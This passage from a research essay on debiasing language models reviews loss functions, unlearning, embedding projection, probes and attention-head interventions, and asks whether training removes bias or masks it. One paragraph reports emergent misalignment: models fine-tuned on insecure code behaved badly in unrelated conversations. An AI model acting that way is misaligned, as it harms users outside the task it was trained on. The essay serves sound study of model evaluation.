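HEIMAT, a method from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, compares the model's predictions for different groups directly. It generates prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as "this young woman works in a hospital as a" and the same words with "man". The loss is the average distance between each group's predictions, pᵢ, and the mean of all the groups' predictions, p̄:

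L = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model continues with "nurse" 80% of the time and "doctor" 20% for the woman, but 40% and 60% for the man. The mean is 60% for "nurse" and 40% for "doctor", and the loss is 0.086. The loss would be zero if the model wrote "nurse" 80% of the time for both, because HEIMAT penalizes only unequal treatment.

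Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, for example a fair one (y⁺) and a stereotyped one (y⁻). A widely used version, direct preference optimisation, has this loss:

−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1, doubling the probability of the fair answer and halving that of the stereotyped one lowers the loss to 0.63. *Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies this loss to written reasoning, comparing only how the two answers continue from a chosen step onwards.

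Unlearning starts from the stereotyped text and makes it less probable. Done alone, this can wreck a model, so the BiasUnlearn method of Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, combines three losses:

L = 0.4 L(forget) + 0.4 L(retain) + 0.2 L(unrelated)

The "forget" loss falls as stereotyped sentences become less probable than they were originally. The "retain" loss falls as sentences that contradict the stereotype become more probable, and the last term penalises changes in the model's predictions for unrelated text. If the model starts to assign higher probability to the contradicting sentences for one kind of bias, the procedure swaps the two sets and continues training. Liu and colleagues say they want to equalise probabilities rather than remove the association between a group and a word, so "unlearning" is a rather strong name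 for the method.

All these losses depend only on the probabilities the model gives to text, so a model that has lost its bias can have the same loss as one that masks it. Terms that protect the model's other abilities may favour masking, because they penalise changes outside the training topic and so reward a narrow correction.

### Removing gender from word embeddings

Researchers met this problem before large language models existed. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, treated gender bias in word embeddings as a direction. As *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* explains, they took the differences between the vectors of pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main direction g that these differences share, and subtracted each word's component along it:

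v′ = v − (v · g)g

The table shows the effect on three invented vectors whose first number is the gender component.

| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.7, 0.1) | (0, 0.7, 0.1) |
| hairdresser | (0.5, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.8, 0.2) |
| engineer | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.8) |

After the projection, no word leans towards either gender, so a test that compares words with "he" and "she" along this direction would find no bias. But the biased words are still grouped much as before. "Nurse" and "hairdresser" have a cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.26 for "nurse" and "engineer". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) found the same thing in real embeddings.

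This is a clear case of masking, at least for any program that uses the groups. A program given only the information that hairdressers are stereotypically female could infer the same about nurses, because the two words have similar vectors. The surviving bias looks most like Johnson's unrepresented rule, since it now lies in the similarities between words rather than in their link to "woman". It gives no evidence about beliefs, because these vectors can't express a claim.

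### Six checks after training

An experimenter can look for a remaining bias in six places. Each is generally further from the training examples than the one before and takes more work to test. The examples in the table assume that developers have trained a model to choose pronouns for nurses evenly.

| Check | Example | What a remaining bias suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New wordings | Other sentences about a nurse's coat | Training changed only particular sentences |
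| New tasks | Planning lockers, writing a short story | Training changed only the choice of pronoun |
| Untrained groups | Pronouns for secretaries and plumbers | Training missed a shared cause, or there isn't one |
| Indirect measures | The word list with Julia and Ben | Training changed answers only where the topic is obvious |
| Realistic decisions | Ranking full CVs for a named hospital | The earlier tests were too simple |
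| Further unrelated training | Fine-tuning on recipes, then repeating the other checks | The old state survived, if the bias had been gone before |

The experimenter should also run every check on the original model, and confirm that the debiased model still works, because a damaged model can score as unbiased. When Liu and colleagues left the "retain" loss out of BiasUnlearn, GPT-2 Large preferred the stereotyped sentence 47.6% of the time on StereoSet, close to the ideal of 50%. But it preferred a meaningful sentence to an irrelevant one only 58% of the time, compared with 93% under the full method.

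### New wordings and new tasks

BiasUnlearn has some of the best published evidence of generalization. Liu and colleagues trained four models on one part of StereoSet and tested them on another, then on CrowS-Pairs, whose sentences come from a different source. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on the sentences in StereoSet that contradict stereotypes, as a form of counterfactual training. The table gives the percentage of cases in which Mistral 7B preferred the stereotyped sentence.

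| Version of Mistral 7B | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 63 | 55 | 70 |
| Counterfactual training | 48 | 59 | 54 | 71 |
| BiasUnlearn | 50 | 51 | 47 | 51 |

Counterfactual training removed the bias measured by StereoSet but left most of the bias measured by CrowS-Pairs. This result, like Lutz and colleagues' comparison of two copies of BERT, could be explained by either separate associations or a general belief that the training didn't change.

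BiasUnlearn seems to have generalized much better, but Liu and colleagues tested a different saved version of each model on CrowS-Pairs than on StereoSet. If they chose that version because it did well on CrowS-Pairs, some of the improvement comes from the selection.

The other tests of BiasUnlearn used the same version of the model as the StereoSet test, which makes their results easier to interpret. GPT-4 judged 50% of the original Llama 3 8B chat model's continuations of gender-related text to be biased, and 25% after BiasUnlearn. The figure fell from 42% to 26% for race and from 52% to 30% for religion. In single replies to a user, bias about race fell from 21% to 13%, but bias about gender hardly changed, from 22% to 21%. In longer conversations, excluding refusals, bias fell from 68% to 45% for gender and from 58% to 28% for religion.

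The debiasing partly generalized, since a correction confined to the sentences in StereoSet couldn't produce these results. This doesn't favour either main account, because weakening a link between concepts and weakening a belief should both affect free text.

Liu and colleagues also measured how much ordinary post-training had changed the same stereotypes. Llama 3 8B preferred the stereotyped sentence 67.7% of the time as a pretrained model and 66.0% as a chat model. Mistral 7B scored 65.2% in both forms. Post-training may have changed what these models say in a chat, but it left this preference almost unchanged, as we would expect if it masks the bias.

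They then copied the weight changes that BiasUnlearn had made in the pretrained Llama into the chat version, without further training, and the chat version's score fell from 66.0% to 50.8%. They conclude that pretraining fixes the bias so deeply that ordinary fine-tuning can't modify it. But their own counterfactual training, which is ordinary fine-tuning, had already brought the pretrained Llama down to 55.2% on StereoSet. The copying does suggest that both versions produce the bias in much the same way. It doesn't show whether BiasUnlearn removed the bias or masked it, because either kind of change could be copied just as easily.

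A test can also reword a prompt by changing its context. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) keeps the stereotype the same and varies the place and year of the scene, whether the speaker is talking directly or gossiping, and how similar the audience is to the speaker. Gossip is a good choice because it implies that nobody will hold the speaker to account. If a model has learned a rule about what is acceptable to say, the bias should vary with these settings, even if they don't affect whether the stereotype is true.

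### Groups that the training left out

In *Open-DeBias*, Rani, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the BBQ questions about pairs of people to test whether debiasing transfers to new groups. They added small trainable modules to an older model, DeBERTa, and trained these on 500 questions about each of five topics: age, gender, disability, religion and social class. They then tested the model on questions about race, nationality, physical appearance and sexual orientation. When the context gave too little information, the model correctly chose "unknown" 95% to 100% of the time. When the context contained the answer, it was right 91% to 99% of the time, so it hadn't just learned to say "unknown" to everything.

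A multilingual model trained on the English questions also did well in Korean, scoring 71% to 100% on ambiguous questions about the same four topics. This is strong generalization, but probably of the skill of detecting when the text doesn't contain the answer. That skill is enough to answer ambiguous BBQ questions correctly for any group in any language.

Another result in the paper supports that reading. Rani and colleagues built a larger set of questions from picture captions, including some that have nothing to do with social groups. For example, one caption mentions a woman under a pink umbrella, and the right answer to a question about the weather is "unknown". DeBERTa trained on questions about age, gender, geography, size and weather answered 87% of questions about mealtimes correctly, compared with 38% for a version trained only on general question answering. This improvement did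 not require changing any stereotype about a social group.

Another model trained this way, RoBERTa, barely changed on StereoSet, which offers no "unknown" option. It preferred the stereotyped sentence 56% of the time before training and 55% after. Its bias on this test was already small, so the result doesn't prove that training masked the bias, but it is consistent with the model having learned when to abstain while keeping its preferences. The experiment favors neither the associative nor the belief account.

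HEIMAT's results can't be explained so easily, because its loss has nothing to do with abstaining. Lan and colleagues trained BERT on gender and race alone, and its preference for stereotyped sentences in CrowS-Pairs fell from 58% to 50% for gender and to 47% for race. The table shows the results for the other kinds of bias.

| Untrained bias | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Social class | 60 | 54 |
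| Nationality | 63 | 64 |
| Religion | 71 | 44 |
| Age | 55 | 63 |
| Sexual orientation | 68 | 45 |
| Physical appearance | 63 | 59 |
| Disability | 62 | 58 |

Five of the seven untrained scores moved closer to 50%, though two of those overshot it, and the bias about age grew. Across the three English models that were tested, 15 of the 21 untrained scores moved closer to 50%. Lan and colleagues suggest that different biases are connected inside the model.

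Either shared links between groups or a general belief about people of low status would explain some of the spread. But the largest shift was in religion, which has no obvious logical connection to gender or race, so the training may just have disturbed the model's preferences in general, as the MEND edits probably did.

One of their examples also shows that a lower score can mean little. Before HEIMAT, Llama 2 continued a sentence about a Black man with text in which a white police officer kills him. Afterwards, the continuation described him as in a coma after a serious accident. Lan and colleagues count this as progress because the new text no longer blames anyone, but the man still comes to harm.

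Debiasing a model for one group can also worsen its treatment of others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* reports 160 experiments on ten models with four methods: prompts, BiasEdit, and two ways of subtracting a bias direction from the model's activations. Results for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, and results for other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests.

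These percentages refer to a combined score, which multiplies how often the model prefers meaningful sentences by a factor for fairness. A model that prefers meaningful sentences 90% of the time and stereotyped ones 60% of the time scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If its preference for meaningful sentences drops to 80%, the score falls to 64 with no change in bias. Some of the harm to other groups is therefore a loss of coherence. None of the four methods is standard fine-tuning, but the result is a good reason to test groups left out of the training for harm as well as for improvement.

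### When the prompt never names the group

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested models for racism without mentioning race, by giving them the same content in African American Vernacular English and in standard English. An invented example is "he be working late" and "he usually works late". Since the content is the same, any difference in how a model describes the speaker must come from the dialect.

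According to the summary in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the models described speakers of the African American dialect with worse adjectives than any recorded in studies of human stereotypes about African Americans since the 1930s. When the prompt named the race, their descriptions were comparatively favourable. Larger models had the same bias about dialect, and training on human feedback widened the gap between the two kinds of description. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) adds that the gap was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

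*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* attributes the gap to training that masks racism on the surface and leaves the associations from pretraining intact. This is the natural explanation if the same state underlies both measures. The model would infer that the speaker is probably Black, and the stereotype would then affect its description unless the word "Black" triggered a trained rule. But a model could also have a separate prejudice against the dialect itself, just as some people look down on a regional accent without having any opinion of the region. In that case, human feedback would have reduced one bias without affecting the other. Under both explanations, the bias could be an association between the dialect and bad qualities or a belief about the people who speak it, so the experiment doesn't favour either account.

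Human feedback may be a poor tool for removing this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites a study of reward models, which learn to predict human ratings and then score a model's answers during preference training. The study found that these reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American dialect and often preferred the standard version. Training on such scores could reinforce the prejudice it is meant to remove.

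*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning on the dialect itself, using tweets with the same intended meaning in the two dialects. This counterfactual fine-tuning reduced the average bias for some traits when the model judged one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't consistently hold when the model saw both tweets together.

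A small bias that remains after training might go unnoticed in separate judgements but still decide a direct comparison, just as GPT-4 discriminated much more when it had to divide two subjects between a man and a woman. The result is therefore good evidence of incomplete generalization but only weak evidence of masking. Naming the dialect made the bias worse in these experiments, whereas naming the race made it milder in the study by Hofmann and colleagues. Perhaps developers had trained the models to be careful with the names of races but not of dialects.

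### Fair answers after stereotyped reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, an experimenter can compare that reasoning with the answer. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to notice and correct stereotypes in its own reasoning. They first trained it on 10,000 BBQ questions with example answers from GPT-4o, then ran two more rounds in which it learned from its own corrections. On 1,000 BBQ questions, its errors fell from 89 to 26.

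They also counted how often the reasoning relied on a stereotype. Among wrong answers, the share with stereotyped reasoning (the "chain-level" rate) fell from 29.2% (26 of 89) before training to 23.1% (6 of 26) after. The share of single steps that relied on a stereotype, which also covers the reasoning before correct answers, fell from 9.3% to 8.0%. Errors therefore dropped by 71%, while the share of stereotyped steps dropped by only 14%.

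This looks like unusually visible masking, since the stereotype still appears in the model's reasoning almost as often but no longer determines the answer. If so, the model resembles a person who has a stereotyped thought and overrules it. However, a step that mentions a stereotype in order to reject it may also be counted as stereotyped, and the method trains the model to write such steps. The figures would be more informative if they separated stereotypes the model used from those it rejected.

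Outside the training data, accuracy rose from 52% to 66% on questions about granting credit and from 69% to 71% on CrowS-Pairs, but stayed at about 72% on judging toxic comments. Feng and colleagues report replicating the result with Llama 3.1 8B, but nearly all of its scores after training match Qwen's to the decimal place. Two different models are very unlikely to do that, so the replication adds little evidence.

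Their most worrying result came from a control model that they trained only to give unbiased answers, not to correct biased ones. It got 94% of BBQ questions right, but its accuracy fell to 24% when they prompted it to review and correct an answer. The original Qwen fell only from 95% to 91%, so training on unbiased answers had made the model's answers hold up less well under review. The stereotypes may not have returned, because accuracy doesn't measure how many of the wrong answers were stereotyped, and the model also got worse at maths when asked to correct itself. But a company that tested this model only on single questions would have badly overestimated how reliable its unbiased answers were.

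### Hiring with realistic details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether models that are fair on a simple hiring task stay fair on a more realistic one. Karvonen and Marks gave models real CVs with names that suggested the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In the simple version, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than about 2 percentage points in the four open models.

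They then added the name of a company, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap grew from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given Meta's details. The gap disappeared when these models reasoned before answering, but returned when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

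The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, so they can't be the familiar stereotypes from pretraining resurfacing after fine-tuning hid them, which is what masking usually means. The models may have been applying a norm about disadvantaged groups too strongly, as Claude seemed to do when it paired "fat" with pleasant words. Karvonen and Marks suspected that mentions of diversity in Meta's description were causing the gaps, but removing those mentions made little difference.

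GPT-4 had tended to give candidates with Black names the lower-status job when Bai and colleagues made it assign jobs to two people. A single belief that Black people are less competent, used as a premise wherever it was relevant, should have biased the answers in both tasks in the same direction, and so should a single association of fixed strength. The task seems to determine which of several influences has the most effect.

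Written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its explanations never mentioned either. Removing names wouldn't be enough to prevent the bias, because models also favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college over those in the network of a comparable, mostly White college.

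The researchers greatly reduced the gaps, to under 2.5 points in every case, by removing differences between groups from the model's internal activations. The change they derived from names also reduced the bias about colleges, so the model probably represents race in a similar way in both cases. But this result doesn't show whether the bias is an association or a structured belief, because a model that can't detect a candidate's race can't apply either one.

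### Whether a bias returns or spreads

People's old attitudes can return in an unfamiliar context, and a debiased model's old bias might similarly return when a company adapts the model to its own purposes. No published study seems to have trained a debiased model further on something unrelated and measured whether the bias came back.

Suppose the original model writes "she" for nurses 90% of the time and the debiased one 50%. The experimenter fine-tunes both on recipes that don't mention nurses. If the debiased model rises to 75%, the recipes can't have taught it the stereotype, so the old bias must have survived. If it stays at 50%, the experimenter can look for a fainter trace by measuring how quickly the model relearns the bias. If 20 stereotyped sentences bring it back, but the model needs 200 to learn an equally strong bias about an invented job, then something remained, either about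 nurses or about similar jobs that the debiasing missed. Quick relearning wouldn't show whether what remained is an association or a belief.

*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) addresses a related danger, that later fine-tuning adds bias of its own. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a model can do badly on a small group and still have a low loss. The paper's method gives more weight to the examples and groups with the largest errors. After training on the largest of the paper's three sets of sentences about social groups, a small model called ALBERT preferred stereotyped sentences 70% of the time with the ordinary loss and 56% with the new one. The models hadn't been debiased beforehand, so this isn't evidence of either generalization or masking. It does mean that a bias found after further training may be newly learned, so the recipes in the proposed experiment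 must not mention nurses.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a course on security, most of the wider effect disappeared. The text was nearly identical in both cases, so associations between words can hardly explain the difference, and the models must have learned something about the purpose of the code.

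*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread to a "persona", a small set of directions in the model's activations that existed before the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data used these same directions. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning reduced the wider misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without the fine-tuning produced misbehaviour in up to 45.4% of cases. Spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects made the effect broader.

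These experiments suggest another way for debiasing to generalize, though they aren't about stereotypes. A model trained to give fair answers on many subjects might learn to act as a fair-minded assistant. It would then treat groups that weren't in its training better, without any change in what it has stored about nurses. If so, its fairness should disappear when it writes as a different character, such as a gossiping neighbour in 1955, which the settings in *Contextual StereoSet* could test. The debiasing would have generalized to new groups, but the bias would still be masked.

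### Does a hidden bias matter?

People who think fine-tuning can remove a bias can reasonably explain most of the failures. Developers had seldom trained the models on dialects or company descriptions, so the biases found there may be separate ones that nobody has tried to remove yet. BiasUnlearn reduced stereotypes in free text after training on very different material. If critics can dismiss every success by saying the bias must be hidden somewhere else, no result could count against the claim that fine-tuning only masks bias.

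The case for masking is strongest where two measures of the same bias give different results in one model, as they did in the small Llama models after extra training on harmlessness. The losses used in debiasing do not favor removal over masking, and Gonen and Goldberg showed that bias can remain in embeddings after the test used to measure it no longer detects it. For large language models, the evidence supports masking in some cases and partial removal in others, but it rarely shows whether the bias came from an association or a belief.

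A company might reasonably reply that it doesn't care about a bias that never affects behaviour. Nobody loses a job over such a bias, and people aren't usually called prejudiced for knowing a stereotype that they never act on. But a state that never affects behaviour wouldn't count as a masked bias.

It is hard to establish that a hidden bias will never affect a model's decisions. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 300 pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, and every pair gets the same decision. The true rate of unequal decisions could still be about 1%, and this limit applies only to CVs and prompts like those in the test. Karvonen and Marks produced large gaps by adding a few paragraphs from a careers page to the prompt. A hospital that uses one fixed prompt for one kind of job can test that prompt thoroughly and may not need to know whether the model still contains the bias. The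 developer of a general chatbot can't foresee the prompts it will receive, so a hidden bias is a practical problem even if no test so far has detected it.

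## Looking for the bias inside the model

Because tests of outputs can't cover every prompt, researchers also look for biases in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They can read these numbers with a probe, or change them and see what happens to the output.

### Reading activations and changing them

At each layer, a model represents each token by a long list of numbers, 3,072 of them in Llama 3.2 3B. To train a probe for gender, an experimenter takes four steps:

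1. Collect sentences with known labels, half of them about women and half about men.
2. Run them through the model and save the activation x at one layer, often at the last token.
3. Find weights θ for which p = σ(θ · x) is close to 1 for the sentences about women and close to 0 for those about men. As before, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on sentences left out of the training.

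In a toy example with two numbers, an activation of (2, −1) and weights of (0.8, 0.3) give θ · x = 1.3, so the probe's estimated probability that the sentence is about a woman is 0.79. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses this method for probes that separate true from false statements, with 70% of the sentences for training and 30% for testing. A probe's accuracy depends heavily on where in the model it is applied. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes separate truth probes for every attention head, a small part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens. Many of these probes did no better than chance, while others did well.

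Training a probe doesn't change the model's activations, but an intervention changes one partway through the computation, and the later layers run on the result. Ablation sets the activation to zero, patching replaces it with the activation from another prompt, and steering adds a chosen direction to it. If replacing an activation from a prompt about Ben with one from a prompt about Julia changes which workshop Ben gets, the model must be using something in that activation.

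### A signal the model may not use

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) cautions that a model can encode information without using it, so even an accurate probing classifier may pick up something that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Suppose a company debiases a model for ranking CVs, and a probe can still tell from the activations whether a candidate is a woman. The model needs that information to write "her experience" but may ignore it when ranking candidates. So a gender signal that remains after debiasing is evidence of masking only if it affects something it shouldn't. Karvonen and Marks found such an effect in the hiring experiments, where removing the differences between groups from the activations changed the decisions.

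In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style had more of the features that linguists associate with women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we", and the other had fewer. Four models tended to give plainer answers to the first style. The researchers then told the model to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name had no significant effect on how complex the text was, while the effect of style was about as large as before.

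Probes on Llama 3.2 3B identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper's results come from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so the probes may have found the gender signal in one model while names had no effect in another. The findings therefore may not show that a single model encodes this information without using it.

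The evidence that Llama uses the style signal is also mixed. When Van Koevering and Field patched activations from one style into the other, the earliest layers had the largest effects, including layer 0, where the probes found no style signal. The patch probably replaced everything that differed between the two requests, including the words. Steering gives better evidence. Adding the direction the probe found made Llama's writing more hesitant, though the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

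Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat style as a proxy for gender. Their result on names counts against this, because a model that wrote more plainly for women should also do so when given a woman's name, unless it treats the name only as text to insert. A link between hesitant requests and plain answers would explain both results without any stored view of women.

### An accurate map that hardly affects the answers

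In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) tested whether a model accurately encodes how social groups differ. The study covers 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus and Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every two groups of the same type, Robbani measured how far apart their answers were in American opinion surveys and how far apart Mistral 7B's activations for them were. If groups with similar opinions also have similar activations, the model represents their differences faithfully.

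The two sets of distances were correlated in some attention heads. The correlation reached 0.63 for groups defined by age and party, after a correction for having searched more than 1,000 locations. A single head in layer 11 had a significant correlation for all six types of group, though the map was weak for combinations of race and religion.

Mistral's predictions depended little on this map. Replacing the whole identity in a prompt, such as changing a young Democrat to an older Republican, moved the predicted opinions by about 0.004 on a scale where the average error was 0.37. Robbani then copied the activations of all 32 attention heads in a layer from one group's prompt into another's. The clearest effect was for groups defined by race and political ideology, which had one of the least faithful maps (0.30). For groups defined by age and party, which had the most faithful map, no effect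 remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The patching results come from one model and only 12 pairs of groups of each type, so real effects could have gone unnoticed. They are still a good reason not to infer that a model is biased because it has an accurate internal representation of group differences. They also count against inferring that a model can't act on a crude representation. A developer who searched only where the probes work best might miss the activations that influence decisions.

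### What a probe's score depends on

A low probe score can mislead as easily as a high one, because the score depends on the test sentences as well as the model. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) imagine an auditor whose gender probe scores 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random sentence with one label above a random sentence with the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same probe scores 0.70 on a more realistic sample, in which about 70% of the sentences mention no group, and 0.55 on a smaller sample with fewer mentions. Depending on the sample, the auditor might call the same model saturated with gender, moderately biased or unbiased.

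Hai and Li found similar results in six real models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 7B, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. Every probe scored 1.000 on the matched pairs. When only 30% of the sentences named a group and the rest had random labels, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

Most of that drop is arithmetic. If the auditor draws one sentence with each label, both name a group in 9% of cases, exactly one does in 42%, and neither does in 49%. A neutral sentence usually gets a middling score, so the probe can rank the two correctly as long as one of them names a group. Otherwise it has to guess. The best possible score is therefore about 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.49/2 = 0.755. The general formula is:

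best score = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

Here α is the share of sentences that name a group, s is the distance between the two groups' activations relative to their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In all 24 combinations of model and topic, s was above 8, so both Φ terms were almost 1 and the score depended almost entirely on α, a property of the text sample.

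Hai and Li also work out when a low score is uninformative. With 300 test sentences and groups this far apart, the best probe has only a 50% chance of detecting the signal if about 5% of the sentences name a group. With 100 sentences, about 9% must name a group for the same chance. Below these percentages, they say, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

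The perfect scores are as suspect as the low ones. A probe that distinguishes "he" from "she" has detected the gender of the person in the sentence, which any competent model has to represent. Hai and Li call this a bias probe, but a probe for a stereotype would have to detect something the text doesn't state, such as a leaning towards "she" after "The nurse was late". Similarly, Pearman and colleagues' probes may only have detected which answer the model had just given.

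### Switching off the heads that carry a stereotype

Islam and colleagues used interventions to find the attention heads behind stereotypes about nationalities. For a controlled comparison, they used a new word for an invented country, which they had trained to evoke a single stereotype. They asked the model what people from that country "are considered" on the road, then asked the same about a real country such as Switzerland. The model answered "aggressive" for the invented country and gave a neutral answer for the real one.

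Each head's output adds to the scores of the possible next words, so the researchers could calculate how much each head raised the score of "aggressive" relative to the neutral answer. To switch off the heads that raised the stereotyped answer's relative score the most, they multiplied those heads' outputs by zero.

Their full method also includes an instruction to avoid stereotypes, so it is hard to know how much the heads contribute. Switching off 12 heads in the original models, without the new word, gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows another model's ratings, from 0 to 3, of how stereotyped the models' text about real countries was.

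| Model | All heads on | 12 random heads off | 12 stereotype heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.34 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.12 | 1.03 | 0.82 |

The chosen heads had a larger effect than random ones in every model. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the drop was 0.27 points with random heads and 0.35 with the chosen ones, which suggests that much of the apparent debiasing there came simply from disturbing the model. In Mistral, the drop was only 0.09 points with random heads, compared with 0.30 with the chosen ones.

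Patching provides better evidence. Islam and colleagues copied the activations of 30 such heads from Llama 3.2 3B with the new word into the original model, whose rating then rose from 1.34 to 1.82. The model with the new word scored 2.00, so those heads accounted for nearly three quarters of the difference.

Switching off the attention heads identified using five stereotypes also weakened others, such as the idea that Indian people love discounts. Islam and colleagues conclude that stereotypes depend on a reusable "bias circuit" that is separate from factual knowledge. The heads might instead supply whatever the model has learned about a country's people, true or false. Checking whether the model can still name the language spoken in Portugal without these heads would help to distinguish the two explanations. The heads seem to have other uses, since switching them off lowered Llama 3.2 3B's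 accuracy on a broad test of knowledge from 61% to 56%.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every bias as a pair of a target and an attribute, and considers only the first token of each answer. The first limit matters more here, because a method that describes every stereotype as a pair can't show that the model stores it as one. A head that moves "aggressive" to the end of the sentence could be moving half of an associated pair or part of a proposition.

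The same calculation could help distinguish masking a bias from removing it. In an invented example, a model originally prefers "she" to "he" for nurses by 9 to 1, or natural log odds of about 2.2, and a few attention heads account for all of that preference.

| Model | Contribution of the stereotype heads | Contribution of everything else | Probability of "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +2.2 | 0 | 90% |
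| Bias removed | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Bias masked | +2.2 | −2.2 | 50% |

The two debiased models give the same answers, but in the masked one, switching off the part that opposes the stereotype would bring "she" back. In a real model, the stereotype might also pass through different heads after fine-tuning, so finding that the original heads have no effect wouldn't prove it had been removed.

### Tying the right job to the right person

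Finding where in a model a stereotype acts doesn't show whether the stereotype has propositional structure. Such structure requires binding, which means tying each attribute to the right individual. "Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist" contains the same names and jobs as "Greg is a physicist and Laura is a nurse", so a model that recorded only which ideas were present couldn't tell the two sentences apart.

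*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025) introduces a method for reading such facts from activations. The method relies on an earlier discovery that a word's activation can contain two parts, one that represents the word's meaning and one that works like a tag. Things that belong together have similar tags. The activations for "Greg" and "nurse" would have similar tags, and those for "Laura" and "physicist" would share a different one.

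Feng and colleagues first trained four probes on Tulu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, to detect names, countries, jobs and foods. Each probe outputs the item whose direction best matches the activation, or nothing if no match is strong enough. For every country, job or food, the method then finds the name with the most similar tag. If the name with the tag most similar to that of "nurse" is "Greg", the method outputs the proposition WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

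The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations with the same facts. They scored each result by dividing the number of correct propositions decoded by the number of distinct propositions in the decoded and true sets combined. If a text contains six facts and the method decodes five of them plus a false one, the score is 5/7, or 0.71. The probes scored within 10% of prompting the model for the same facts. Interventions confirmed that the tags affect which person the model assigns each attribute to.

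They then tested cases in which the model's answers depart from the text, including cases of gender bias. The decoded propositions matched the text more closely than the answers did. So a model can hold an accurate record of who does which job and still give a stereotyped answer.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the method makes good use of the way propositions are built from parts, which lets it find combinations that nobody listed in advance. However, the method covers only three relations, and it infers the relation from the kind of attribute instead of reading it directly, so any job tied to Greg is taken to be a job he does. If the text said that Greg is *not* a nurse, or that he married one, the tags for Greg and *nurse* might still match. By the definitions used so far, a tag that indicates only that Greg and *nurse* belong together is a temporary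 association. To show that the record is propositional, an experimenter would need to find activations that distinguish "Greg is a nurse" from those other sentences, and show that the model uses them.

The probes also read facts about individuals in the prompt, while a stereotype is a generalisation that the model learned earlier. "Nurses are women" names no individual, such as Greg or Laura, to tie an attribute to. A truth probe like the one Slocum and colleagues used on implanted facts could test that sentence directly, but it might respond to what people commonly say.

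A model's internal record may also be incomplete. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) found that two older models represent the current state of a story, such as what a beaker contains, and that changing the representation changes the text in predictable ways. But *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on objects moving between boxes and found no full record of the contents at the last token. The model may instead piece together the contents from earlier parts of the text.

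### How a model uses a premise

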